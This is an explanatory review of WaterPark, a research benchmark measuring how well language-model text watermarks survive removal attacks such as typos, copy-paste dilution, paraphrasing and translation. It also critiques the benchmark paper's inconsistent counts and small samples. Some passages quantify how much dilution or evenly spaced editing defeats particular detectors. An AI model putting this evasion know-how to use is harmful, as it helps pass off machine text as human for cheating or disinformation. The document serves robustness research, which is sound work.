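# WaterPark: a platform for testing the robustness of LLM watermarks

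## What WaterPark tests and how it measures robustness

WaterPark is an open-source platform for testing whether watermarks in machine-written text survive attempts to remove them. A text watermark is a statistical pattern embedded in text as a large language model generates it. Anyone with the secret key can later test a document for it. Developers want watermarks because fluent machine text makes it easier to spread disinformation, write phishing messages and cheat on coursework. The main alternative, training a classifier to tell machine prose from human prose, works less well as models improve. But a watermark helps little if a few typos or a quick paraphrase erases it. Jiacheng Liang, Zian Wang, Spencer Hong, Shouling Ji and Ting Wang built WaterPark to measure how easily such changes erase watermarks, and reported the results in *Watermark under Fire* (2025).

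### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, a later benchmark of attacks on watermarks, set out the steps. The model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

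The software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Usually several tokens are plausible. For example, "sunny", "mild" and "cold" may all fit after "The weather today is". A watermark relies on this choice between tokens, so it is hard to embed one where the wording is nearly fixed, as in a short factual answer.

A watermarking scheme has a generator and a detector that share a secret key. The generator uses the key, the tokens so far and the model's probabilities to change how the next token is chosen, so that the text follows a pattern only a keyholder can recompute. The detector uses the key to score how strongly a text fits the pattern, and reports a watermark if the score reaches a threshold.

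The best-known scheme, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, gives a simple example. The key splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a remainder, and the generator raises the scores of the green tokens. Watermarked text therefore contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WaterBench*, give the usual test:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens in the text, T the total number of tokens, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose γ is one half and the text has 200 tokens. Unwatermarked text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of about 4.2, which would almost never happen by chance. Other schemes influence the choice of token differently, but their detectors also need a threshold for deciding whether a text counts as watermarked.

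### The study and the platform

Liang and his co-authors posted the first version of the paper on 20 November 2024 as "WaterPark: A Robustness Assessment of Language Model Watermarking". By June 2025 they had changed the title to "Watermark under Fire: A Robustness Evaluation of LLM Watermarking", but the platform kept the name WaterPark. They posted the final preprint on 29 September 2025, and the paper appeared that November in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

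Liang and colleagues ask what strengths and limits existing schemes have, especially under attack; how particular design choices affect robustness; and how an operator should run a watermark when someone is trying to defeat it.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of the platform's watermarking schemes. The published abstract lists 10 schemes and 12 attacks. The introduction gives a count dated 15 May 2025, which is 10 schemes in one posted version and 12 in the final one. The paper's taxonomy contains 10 schemes. The results include two more, SynthID-Text (Google DeepMind's text watermark) and EWD (a detection method that gives more weight to tokens the model was less certain about), so 12 is the fuller count.

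The abstract gives a total of 12 attacks, but the attack table has 11 rows. The text describes two kinds of paraphrasing model, a light one that works sentence by sentence and a stronger one called Dipper. Counting them separately would make 12, although the paper never lists all 12. The stated total of eight metrics matches the three detection measures and five text-similarity measures described below.

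Eight of the ten schemes in the taxonomy encode only one bit of information, which is whether the text is watermarked. The other two, CTWL and MPAC, can encode a longer message, such as which model produced the text. The platform also includes tools for comparing next-token probabilities with and without a watermark and for combining attacks.

The WaterPark paper runs its tests on three language models of increasing size: OPT-1.3B, a Llama 3 chat model and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The prompts come from five datasets covering general web text, question answering, story writing, legal questions and summaries of research papers. The headline results use only the Qwen model with the paper summaries.

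Three earlier projects partly overlap with WaterPark. *WaterBench* (Tu and colleagues) adjusts every scheme to the same detection rate and then compares how much each one lowers the quality of a model's answers on nine tasks, without attacking the text. *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) scores schemes on text quality, the number of tokens a detector needs, and resistance to simple tampering. *MarkLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a general toolkit with nine schemes, visualisations of how they work, and 12 evaluation tools, five of which alter the text to test robustness.

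WaterPark focuses almost entirely on attacks. It adds combined attacks, attacks guided by a stand-in detector, and comparisons meant to isolate the effect of a single design choice. WaterPark describes the robustness tests in MarkMyWords as mainly covering one scheme, but MarkMyWords presents tamper resistance as one of three general measures for judging schemes. The two projects therefore differ mainly in how thoroughly they test robustness.

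WaterPark runs each scheme at its default settings, so its rankings partly reflect those defaults. The older benchmarks are stricter about this. Tu and colleagues equalise detection rates before comparing schemes, because they found that the scheme with the worst text quality could outrank every rival if it ran at a weak setting and the others ran at strong ones. Piet and colleagues search hundreds of parameter settings for the best trade-offs.

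### Measuring detection

Most of the results are based on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts that it flags by mistake. Lowering the detection threshold raises both rates.

To compare schemes fairly, Liang and colleagues fix the false positive rate (FPR) at 1% and report the resulting true positive rate (TPR). For example, given 1,000 watermarked texts and 1,000 human answers to the same prompts, they would raise the threshold until only 10 human answers exceed it. If 950 watermarked texts still exceed it, the TPR is 0.95. They would then attack the watermarked texts and keep the threshold the same. If 480 still exceed it, the TPR has dropped to 0.48. WaterPark measures robustness by this drop, which is smaller when the attack is less effective.

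A false positive rate of one per cent is fairly strict for a benchmark but not negligible in use. A university that ran 10,000 human-written essays through such a detector would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

The platform also plots the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Because the AUC includes performance at thresholds with far too many false alarms for practical use, a scheme can have a good AUC and still miss many watermarked texts at 1% FPR.

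### Measuring changes to the text

An attack that turns an essay into gibberish will defeat any detector, and nobody would want the result. WaterPark therefore compares texts before and after a change, using five measures:

- Word error rate (WER) gives the number of mismatched tokens as a percentage of the original's length.
- BLEU looks for short runs of consecutive words that the two texts have in common.
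- BERTScore matches individual tokens by their meaning in context, using numerical representations from the language model BERT.
- P-SP averages such representations over each whole text and compares the two averages.
- MAUVE compares two collections of text, and measures how far their overall distributions diverge.

Liang and colleagues use these measures to compare the original text with its watermarked version, which shows how much the watermark degrades the text. They also compare the watermarked text with the attacked version to see how much damage the attack does.

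The first two measures compare only wording, so even a faithful paraphrase scores badly on them. BERTScore and P-SP better indicate whether the meaning is preserved. None of the five directly tests whether a reader would find the text accurate or well written, and WaterPark recommends adding human judges or a stronger language model where possible.

### The attacker and the attacks

In WaterPark's threat model, the attacker has samples of watermarked and unwatermarked text but no key, and cannot reproduce the watermarking procedure or query the detector. The unwatermarked samples come from people or other models because the attacker cannot turn off the target model's watermark. An attack succeeds if the altered text passes as unwatermarked and keeps its meaning.

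Liang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has few resources and uses a language model weaker than the target. They reason that someone with a better, unwatermarked model could have it write the text instead. Piet and colleagues similarly argue for testing simple edits, because a student who cheats to save time is unlikely to mount a sophisticated attack.

The attacks fall into five classes.

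| Class | Changes to the text | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic variation | Lower-casing; contracting or expanding phrases ("I am", "I'm") | Nothing further |
| Lexical editing | Misspellings, typos, synonyms, swapped words | Word lists for misspellings and synonyms |
| Text mixing | Watermarked passages pasted among unwatermarked ones | Unwatermarked text |
| Paraphrasing | Rewriting, or translation to another language and back | A paraphrasing or translation model |
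| Surrogate-guided | Edits aimed at a stand-in detector | A classifier trained on sample texts |

Even trivial edits can affect detection because detectors work on tokens rather than words, and a typo or change of case can split a word into different tokens. Many schemes also use the preceding tokens to set the watermark pattern at each position, so changing one word can spoil the evidence at several later positions.

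Text mixing dilutes watermarked text with ordinary text. In the green-list example, 65% of the watermarked tokens were green. If only a tenth of a 200-token document comes from that text and the rest is ordinary prose, the expected number of green tokens is 103, and the z-score falls from 4.2 to about 0.4. Liang and colleagues label these attacks by the number and size of the watermarked segments that remain. CP-1-10 leaves one segment that makes up 10% of the final text, while CP-3-25 leaves three segments of 25% each.

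WaterPark paraphrases text mainly with Dipper, a model with adjustable strength. DP-40 means a lexical change setting of 40%. A second number, if present, sets how much of the text Dipper reorders. The translation attack converts the text from English into French and back.

An attacker who cannot access the real detector can use a surrogate-guided attack. With enough samples, the attacker can train a generic detector, a classifier that separates watermarked from unwatermarked text without the key. The attacker then adjusts the text to evade this classifier, hoping it will also evade the real detector.

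### Removal and spoofing

All of these are removal attacks, which let machine text pass as human by making the detector miss it. In a spoofing attack, a forger instead produces text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. The forger can use this to blame a company for an abusive message that its model never wrote. Spoofing therefore makes a positive result from the detector less trustworthy.

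WaterPark does not test spoofing. Liang and colleagues mention it only in their related work section, when discussing "stealing" attacks, which infer a scheme's green list from its output. They say they focus on removal because it can target any scheme and has serious practical consequences, such as disinformation and academic cheating. Stealing can also make removal easier, but none of the 11 attacks in their table relies on it.

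Leaving out spoofing was common at the time. Piet and colleagues put it out of scope, and Pan and colleagues list it among the scenarios that MarkLLM may not cover. Li and colleagues tested it in 2026 against the green-list scheme. With their most successful method, the detector accepted between 98% and 100% of the forged texts, and between 47% and 64% were accepted and also passed a check on text quality. A scheme's score in WaterPark doesn't measure how well it resists such forgeries.

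## How the schemes differ in design, and what each choice does

Liang and colleagues classify ten schemes by three design choices: what the watermark's randomness depends on, how the generator changes the selection of the next token, and how the detector tests a text. They then compare pairs of schemes that differ mainly in one choice to see how much that choice affects robustness.

| Scheme | Main idea | Randomness from | Token choice | Detector |
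|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGRL | Green list that changes with the text | Earlier tokens | Shift | Score |
| UG | One fixed green list | Key alone | Shift | Score |
| UPV | Neural network picks the green tokens | Earlier tokens | Shift | Trained network |
| SIR | Neural network adjusts every token's score | Earlier tokens | Reweight | Score |
| UB | Changes that cancel out on average over keys | Earlier tokens | Reweight | Likelihood ratio |
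| DIP | Relative of UB that detects without the model | Earlier tokens | Reweight | Score |
| GO | Random draw that the key and text determine | Earlier tokens | Transform | Score |
| RDF | Random draw that the key and position determine | Position | Transform | Score, with alignment |
| CTWL | Carries a longer message | Earlier tokens | Reweight | Trained network |
| MPAC | Carries a longer message | Earlier tokens | Transform | Score |

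Eight of the ten schemes take their randomness from earlier tokens. Of the other two, RDF uses position and UG uses the key alone, so any finding about either option rests on a single scheme.

### Context dependency

At each position t, the generator needs a number r_t that looks random but that the detector can recompute. It gets this number from a keyed hash function, f_k, whose output nobody can predict without the key k. Schemes differ in what they put into the function.

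An index-dependent scheme uses only the position:

r_t = f_k(t)

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes the original design of RDF. The generator and detector share a long sequence of random numbers, and the generator moves through the sequence as it produces text.

A text-dependent scheme uses the w tokens before the current one. GO, by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, joins them together and hashes the result:

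r_t = f_k(x_{t−w} ‖ … ‖ x_{t−1})

WaterPark sets w to 3 for GO. For TGRL, the green-list scheme, Liang and colleagues give a formula that hashes each earlier token separately and keeps the smallest value:

r_t = min(f_k(x_{t−w}), …, f_k(x_{t−1}))

The basic version of TGRL, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), hashes only the previous token. With one token, the two formulas are the same. WaterPark's list of default settings doesn't specify a window size for TGRL.

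A context-free scheme uses the same value r_t = r at every position t, and r depends only on the key. In UG, the same tokens are therefore green throughout every text generated with that key.

If an attacker replaces 20% of the tokens at random, a position in GO keeps its signal only when its own token and the three before it are all unchanged, which happens with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%. In TGRL, which uses only one earlier token, the probability is 0.8^2, or 64%. In UG only the token itself has to be unchanged, so 80% of positions keep their signal. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao et al., 2023), the paper on UG, puts its robustness to edits at twice that of TGRL, because one replaced token can disrupt the signal at two positions in TGRL but only one in UG.

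A long window is even weaker against an attacker who spaces edits evenly. If a scheme hashes four earlier tokens, replacing every fifth token puts one change in every window. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that replacing this 20% of tokens is enough to evade detection.

Position-based randomness is equally robust to replacements, since changing a word does not change its position. But inserting or deleting a word shifts every later token by one position, so RDF needs a special detector, described below.

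Long windows have advantages that a robustness score doesn't measure. When one earlier token sets the green list, an observer with enough text can learn the list from the tokens that tend to follow it. Short windows also make text repetitive. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked the instruction-following model Alpaca-7B for various lists while using a GO-style watermark that hashed one token. The watermark produced the same random numbers after every comma, and likewise after every line break, so the model's lists degenerated into repetition.

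To test the effect of context dependency, Liang and colleagues compare TGRL with UG. The two perform similarly under most attacks, but UG does consistently better when Dipper rewrites the text. When Dipper is set to 60% lexical change with some reordering, TGRL's detection rate falls sharply while UG's falls only a little. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the rewriting changing the context, which gives TGRL's detector the wrong green lists.

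The green list also differs in size, covering a quarter of the vocabulary in TGRL and half in UG. This difference probably doesn't explain why UG holds up better under paraphrasing. Suppose both schemes add the same bonus of 2 to green tokens and the model finds every token equally likely. In 200 tokens, TGRL would then produce about 142 green tokens, compared with 50 expected by chance, for a z-score of 15. UG would produce about 176, compared with 100 expected by chance, for a z-score of 11, so its signal would be weaker than TGRL's before any paraphrasing.

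Better evidence comes from varying only the hash within TGRL. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the text. Watermarks that hashed a short window of earlier tokens survived best. With long windows, a hash that mixed all the earlier tokens did badly, while the minimum hash stayed strong. The minimum hash changes only if the attacker removes the token with the smallest value or adds one with a smaller value. If two of four tokens disappear, it still has a 50% chance of staying the same. Text-dependent schemes can therefore differ considerably in robustness, depending on how many earlier tokens they use and how they combine them.

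### Generation strategy

Liang and colleagues distinguish three ways the generator can use its random number to influence the next token.

**Distribution shift** adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the scores of green tokens before the softmax step:

new score of v = score of v + δ if v is green, and score of v otherwise

TGRL, UG and UPV use this method. In TGRL the default bonus is 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. The bonus has a large effect when many tokens are plausible and little effect when one dominates. Suppose "Obama" has a 99% probability after "Barack" and is red. Even if every alternative is green, the probability of "Obama" falls only to about 93%. The bonus therefore rarely forces an absurd word into the text. In UPV, a neural network chooses the green tokens from the model's most likely candidates.

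**Distribution reweight** changes each token's probability or score individually. SIR trains a neural network to predict a separate adjustment for every token, with all the adjustments adding up to zero. UB instead tries to keep the model's original distribution intact on average over keys. It has two variants:

- Delta-reweighting draws one token according to the model's probabilities, using the key's randomness, and raises its probability to 1.
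- Gamma-reweighting shuffles the vocabulary, removes the first half of the probability, and doubles what remains.

The formula in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), a paper on stealing watermarks, shows that the gamma variant removes half of the probability mass, which may belong to a few tokens or to thousands. Doubling the rest then brings the total back to 1. Liang and colleagues instead describe the variant as rejecting half of the vocabulary. In the example below, the shuffled order is mild, sunny, wet, cold, so the scheme removes "mild" and part of "sunny". The next column uses the reverse order.

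| Token | Model's probability | After one shuffle | After the reverse shuffle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cold | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Any single shuffle changes the probabilities greatly, but averaging the probabilities from each order and its reverse gives the original values. DIP works similarly.

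WaterPark uses UB's delta variant by default, but Liang and colleagues attribute several of UB's failures to its rejecting half the vocabulary, which resembles only the gamma variant. The explanation may still be roughly right, since both variants can rule tokens out completely, but it doesn't describe the mechanism used in the default settings.

**Distribution transform** leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. GO and the main version of RDF use the Gumbel-max trick. The key gives each token i a random number r_i between 0 and 1, and the generator picks the token with the highest value of

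r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the model's probability for that token. Take the same four words and suppose their random numbers are 0.5 for "sunny", 0.9 for "cold", 0.8 for "mild" and 0.95 for "wet". The formula gives 0.18, 0.70, 0.33 and 0.60, so the generator writes "cold". "Wet" had the highest random number but too low a probability to win. Over many sets of random numbers, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The chosen tokens tend to have high random numbers, and the detector looks for that pattern.

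RDF also has a version that shuffles the vocabulary once, adds up the probabilities in that order, and picks the token at which the total reaches r_t. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the Gumbel-max version needed only a third to a half as many tokens as this one for comparable detection.

Distribution transform preserves the model's original distribution, as Liang and colleagues say, but only for a single draw with fresh random numbers. GO reuses its random numbers whenever the same three tokens recur, so it still favours some phrases across a text, and Kuditipudi and colleagues do not count it as distortion-free.

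The choice of strategy matters most in short texts. In WaterPark's tests with OPT-1.3B on general web text, GO and RDF reached 100% detection with only 20 tokens, at a 1% false positive rate, while UG reached only about 50%. Beyond 100 tokens, most schemes came close to 100%. Liang and colleagues explain that in GO and RDF, the next token is fully determined once the random numbers are set, which gives a stronger signal per token than a preference for green tokens.

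Part of this gap comes from UG's settings. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that RDF only slightly outperformed TGRL at its usual settings on OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, but TGRL noticeably outperformed RDF on Alpaca-7B, whose answers are more predictable. TGRL's bonus makes the text less predictable, which leaves more room for a watermark. RDF cannot do this because it must keep the original probabilities.

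WaterPark's paired comparison uses TGRL and GO, which both depend on earlier tokens and both add up scores. GO detects more of the texts after copy-paste attacks. The two schemes hash earlier tokens differently, but this should matter little here, since a pasted passage keeps its own context except at the start. Watermark strength is a bigger problem, because WaterPark compares the schemes only at their default settings, and a larger bonus would strengthen TGRL's signal but lower text quality somewhat. The result shows that GO has the stronger signal at those settings, but not how much of the advantage comes from the strategy itself.

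### Detection method

Most schemes use score-based detection. The detector recomputes the random number at each position, scores how well the token fits it, and adds up the results:

S = s(x_1, r_1) + … + s(x_n, r_n)

For TGRL, s is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. For GO, s is −log(1 − r), where r is the random number of the token that appears in the text. Ordinary text averages 1 per token on this scale. The word "cold" in the example above, with an r of 0.9, scores 2.3.

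TGRL's default settings illustrate how far such a sum can be diluted before detection fails at a 1% false positive rate. With a green share of 0.25, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, which puts the threshold at about 65. If 60% of the tokens in watermarked text are green, an intact text has 120, well above the threshold. If only 10% of the text carries the watermark, the expected number is 12 from the 20 watermarked tokens plus 45 from the other 180, or 57 in total, so the detector will usually miss the text. Under these assumptions, about 21% of the text must be watermarked for an even chance of detection.

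Scattered edits do less harm than the context example might suggest. If random replacements leave a green-list scheme's signal at only 41% of positions, the expected count is still about 79, well above 65, so a long text's watermark is weaker but still detectable.

A detector can also recover some of the watermark signal lost to dilution. In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose searching for the stretch of text with the highest z-score instead of testing the whole document. The 20 watermarked tokens above have a z-score of about 3.6 on their own, compared with 1.1 for the full text. However, searching many stretches produces more high scores by chance, so the detection threshold has to be higher.

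RDF's detector handles insertions and deletions by aligning the text with the random numbers. It uses an edit distance, which measures how much one sequence must change to match another. At each step it takes the cheapest of three options:

- match the next token with the next random number, and pay a cost that depends on the fit;
- skip a random number, and pay a fixed penalty;
- skip a token, and pay the same penalty.

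If someone deletes a word in the middle of a passage, the detector can skip one random number and match the rest correctly. Its score measures mismatch, so a low value points to a watermark, whereas in TGRL and GO a high value does. Kuditipudi and colleagues judge whether a score is low enough by comparing it with scores calculated using other random keys.

UB uses what Liang and colleagues call differential-based detection. It compares the probability of each token with and without the watermark:

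s(i) = log [ watermarked probability of x_i / original probability of x_i ]

The detector must therefore be able to run the original model, which an outside party often cannot do. UB's hard reweighting adds another weakness. If an edit introduces a token that the watermark had ruled out, the fraction is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A single such token makes the whole sum minus infinity, so UB has a more robust variant of the score.

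UPV and CTWL use a trained network as the detector. UPV's detector classifies the text as a whole and shares part of its structure with the network that picks green tokens.

UPV can also use an ordinary green-list count, which makes it the cleanest of the paired comparisons because only the detector changes. UPV's creators had said that the network resists paraphrasing better than the count does. Liang and colleagues found no significant advantage, and the count was more robust against weaker attacks such as misspelling and swapping words. For UPV, at least, the trained detector added uncertainty without improving robustness.

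The other detection pair is RDF and GO, which both use distribution transform. With text length fixed, RDF was slightly more robust to lexical editing. It did worse under heavy text mixing such as CP-3-10, where lengths varied a lot, and Liang and colleagues conclude that alignment is sensitive to length. RDF's small advantage under lexical editing may not come from alignment, though. Its randomness depends on position, while GO's depends on three earlier tokens, so a single typo can disrupt one position in RDF and four in GO.

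Kuditipudi and colleagues had already separated the two effects by testing RDF's generator with and without the edit-distance step. On passages of 35 tokens, both detectors were about equally robust to replaced tokens, but the edit-distance version was far more robust to insertions and deletions. It also did noticeably better after translation into Russian and back, though not after translation into French and back. Edit-distance alignment therefore helps mainly when an attack changes the position of words.

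The first version of the WaterPark paper called these comparisons "causal analysis", though it noted that a scheme's parts are often hard to separate. UB's likelihood-ratio detector, for example, is closely tied to how UB reweights probabilities. The final version calls the comparisons "controlled comparative analysis" and lists this difficulty as a limitation. The new name is more accurate, although only the UPV pair is strictly controlled.

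### SynthID-Text and EWD

SynthID-Text uses tournament sampling. The generator draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and gives them random scores based on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidates compete in rounds, which higher scores win, and the final winner is added to the text. The detector checks whether the tokens in a document have higher scores than expected by chance. The taxonomy table omits SynthID-Text and EWD, but in WaterPark's terms SynthID-Text is text-dependent and score-based. Its generator is closest to distribution transform, since it changes how tokens are drawn without adding a bonus.

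EWD refines the green-list count, which weights all tokens equally, by giving little weight to tokens where the model had almost no choice and the watermark could not have had an effect. This should help most with code and other predictable text, but detection then requires running a language model over the document to estimate the uncertainty at each token. Because EWD can work on text from TGRL's generator, comparing the two on the same texts would isolate the effect of the detector as cleanly as the UPV pair does.

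## Which schemes stayed detectable under attack

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote summaries of research papers watermarked with each scheme, and Liang and colleagues then attacked the texts. RDF and UG stayed the most detectable. GO nearly matched them except under paraphrasing attacks. Each of the other four schemes in the table below lost most of its detections under at least one attack.

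The figures are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate. CP-1-10 leaves a tenth of the text watermarked, and DP-40 applies Dipper at 40% lexical change.

| Scheme | No attack | Typos | CP-1-10 | DP-40 | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDF | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.978 |
| UG | 0.993 | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.921 |
| GO | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.864 | 0.560 | 0.667 |
| TGRL | 0.993 | 0.222 | 0.000 | 0.485 | 0.222 |
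| SIR | 0.978 | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| UB | 0.980 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 0.255 |
| UPV | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.240 |

UPV detected only 40% of its watermarked texts before any attack, so its low scores in the other columns are not entirely due to the attacks. Translation lowered its detection rate by 16 percentage points, and typos lowered it to zero. Liang and colleagues find that UPV raises more false alarms than TGRL, which makes it hard to reach a good detection rate while keeping false alarms at 1%.

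The full results also include DIP, which did well against some attacks and badly against others, and SynthID-Text, whose scores are close to TGRL's.

### Results by type of attack

Lower-casing text and contracting or expanding phrases did the least harm overall. RDF and GO stayed above 0.99, and TGRL and UG fell to 0.83 at worst, but SIR dropped from 0.98 to between 0.42 and 0.58. UPV lost nothing on Qwen, but in the first version of the paper, which relied mainly on OPT-1.3B, Liang and colleagues named it as the only scheme that these changes weakened. They explained that its trained detector picks up general features of style.

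Typos and swapped words reduced detection far more than synonyms or common misspellings did. UB's detection rate fell to 0.03 after typos and to zero after swaps, but stayed above 0.9 after the other two edits. Liang and colleagues attribute the drops to broken tokens and, in text-dependent schemes, disrupted context. They attribute UB's collapse to its hard reweighting.

GO is also text-dependent, but it still detected 96% of texts after typos and 98% after swaps, compared with 22% and 43% for TGRL. Context dependency therefore cannot fully explain which schemes stayed detectable. GO's stronger signal per token probably makes up for the positions it loses.

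The schemes differed most under text mixing. With only a tenth of each text watermarked, RDF, GO and UG still detected 86% or 87% of texts, while TGRL detected none, which agrees with the earlier calculation for a 200-token text. TGRL's detection rate rose to between 67% and 83% when a quarter or more of the text was watermarked. UPV detected none even when three quarters was watermarked. Liang and colleagues suggest that the inserted passages disrupt the overall features UPV's network relies on.

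WaterPark attributes the success of RDF and GO to the stronger signal from distribution transform. This doesn't explain UG's result, because UG adds a bonus to green tokens, as TGRL does. A 200-token text with a tenth of its tokens from UG would have only about 110 green tokens even if every watermarked token were green, and the detection threshold is about 116. When only a tenth of the text is watermarked, a detector that counts green tokens would need texts of more than 1,000 tokens to catch 86% of them. UG also scored lower when 25% or 30% of the text was watermarked (0.71) than when 10% was (0.86), although more of the watermark had survived. UG's CP-1-10 score therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

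Copy-pasting also degrades the text more than the other attacks do, because it disrupts the text's order and can insert duplicate passages. Most of the other attacks largely preserved the meaning, as measured by BERTScore and P-SP on texts from GO.

Under paraphrasing, UG did best against Dipper and RDF against translation. Liang and colleagues say this is because neither scheme depends on the earlier words. GO's rate fell to 0.64 after a light Dipper rewrite and 0.56 after DP-40. A paraphrase replaces tokens throughout the text, so, unlike a copy-paste attack, it leaves few long stretches of GO's watermark intact.

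### Stronger paraphrasing

Liang and colleagues also raised Dipper's lexical change to 60% and had it reorder part of the text. Most schemes were detected less often as the setting rose. UG was the steadiest, and RDF did better than TGRL and GO at the strongest settings. The paper gives a rough ranking in which context-free schemes best resist increasing intensity, followed by index-dependent and then text-dependent schemes.

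Unusually, UPV was hard to detect after mild rewriting but somewhat easier to detect at 60%. Repeated runs gave the same result, which Liang and colleagues attributed to the instability of UPV's neural network.

The ranking and the main table use different settings. In the paper's table of Dipper settings, the figures for 20% and 40% lexical change match the results for OPT-1.3B on general web text, not those for Qwen on paper summaries. OPT-1.3B is also the model on which RDF resists Dipper best. On the LLaMA model, RDF's rate at DP-40 was 0.30, slightly below TGRL's 0.33, so using position instead of earlier tokens gave no advantage there.

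### Earlier claims that WaterPark revises

The biggest revision to earlier findings concerns UG. Liang and colleagues conclude that it resists paraphrasing better than the other schemes, although they cite the MarkMyWords benchmark for the view that it is not robust because its green list never changes. The Qwen results support their conclusion, as at least 88% of UG's texts stayed detectable under both Dipper settings and translation, while TGRL fell as low as 22%. But the claim is too broad, since RDF beat UG under translation on Qwen and under DP-40 on OPT-1.3B. It also does not cover an attacker who has learned the fixed list.

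The paper also revises or confirms claims about four other schemes:

- **UPV.** Its creators reported that it withstands rewriting better than TGRL. On Qwen the order is reversed, with 0.08 for UPV and 0.49 for TGRL at DP-40.
- **SIR.** Its creators reported strong resistance to paraphrasing. Liang and colleagues find that this weakens as the rewriting becomes more intense.
- **UB.** An earlier result had UB resisting word substitution better than TGRL. WaterPark finds the two about equal when the attacker uses synonyms, and UB much weaker under paraphrasing.
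- **RDF.** The claim that it resists substitution better than TGRL holds up.

### Whether the rankings hold on other models

In Liang and colleagues' own figures for paraphrasing, four of the schemes change rank from one language model to another, although they say that the rankings hold across models.

| Scheme | DP-40, OPT | DP-40, LLaMA | DP-40, Qwen | Translation, OPT | Translation, LLaMA | Translation, Qwen |
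|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDF | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| GO | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| SIR | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| UPV | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Under DP-40, RDF ranked first of six schemes on OPT-1.3B but fifth on the LLaMA model. Under translation, it detected nearly every text on Qwen and almost none on LLaMA. The first version of the paper reported this inconsistency more openly. It said that RDF did well on OPT but was not particularly resilient on Llama 2, where only GO stood out.

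Results under text mixing vary just as much by model. UG's detection rate under CP-1-10, which dilutes a text to one tenth, was 0.857 on Qwen, 0.131 on OPT and 0.025 on LLaMA. GO and RDF, the other two schemes that did well on Qwen, had rates of 0.18 and 0.09 on OPT, and no scheme exceeded 0.06 on LLaMA. On OPT and LLaMA, the attack defeated even the schemes that the main table shows as robust.

These comparisons change both the model and the task. Qwen summarised research papers, while the other two models continued general web text, so the type of writing may account for part of the difference. Either way, an operator cannot assume that a score from the main table will carry over to another model and task.

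Some results were more consistent across models. GO detected more than 99% of unattacked texts on all three models, and at least 67% after translation. RDF resisted typos on all three, with detection rates of 96% on OPT, 89% on LLaMA and 98% on Qwen. UPV did poorly under text mixing on every model. UG had the highest detection rate under DP-40 on both Qwen and LLaMA, although on LLaMA it led GO by only one percentage point.

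### How far to trust individual figures

Parts of the paper's discussion describe the OPT results rather than the main table, so its findings are worth checking against the figures for the model in question. For example, TGRL stays close to 100% under lower-casing, contraction and expansion according to the paper, but on Qwen it fell to 0.83 at worst. The paper also describes RDF as weaker under translation than under Dipper, because translation shortens the text and disrupts RDF's length-sensitive detector. This matches the OPT results, where RDF's rate was 0.15 under translation and 0.96 under Dipper at DP-40. On Qwen, RDF did better under translation (0.98) than under DP-40 (0.74).

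It is also unclear which LLaMA model was used. The final version lists "LLaMA3-7B-chat", but Meta released Llama 3 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) and AUC figures match those for Llama2-7B in the first version, so the LLaMA results may come from the older model.

The main table doesn't include sample sizes or confidence intervals. Liang and colleagues answer a question about error bars in the checklist published with the paper by listing detection rates, ROC curves, error analyses and comparative tables, but no error bars.

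Some samples appear to have been small. Ten of UG's 15 scores on Qwen equal a multiple of 1/42 to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely unless Liang and colleagues tested 42 texts or a multiple of 42. All four of TGRL's text-mixing scores are multiples of 1/6. If UG's 0.857 under CP-1-10 means 36 texts out of 42, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.93, which is too wide to separate UG from RDF at 0.872 or GO at 0.864.

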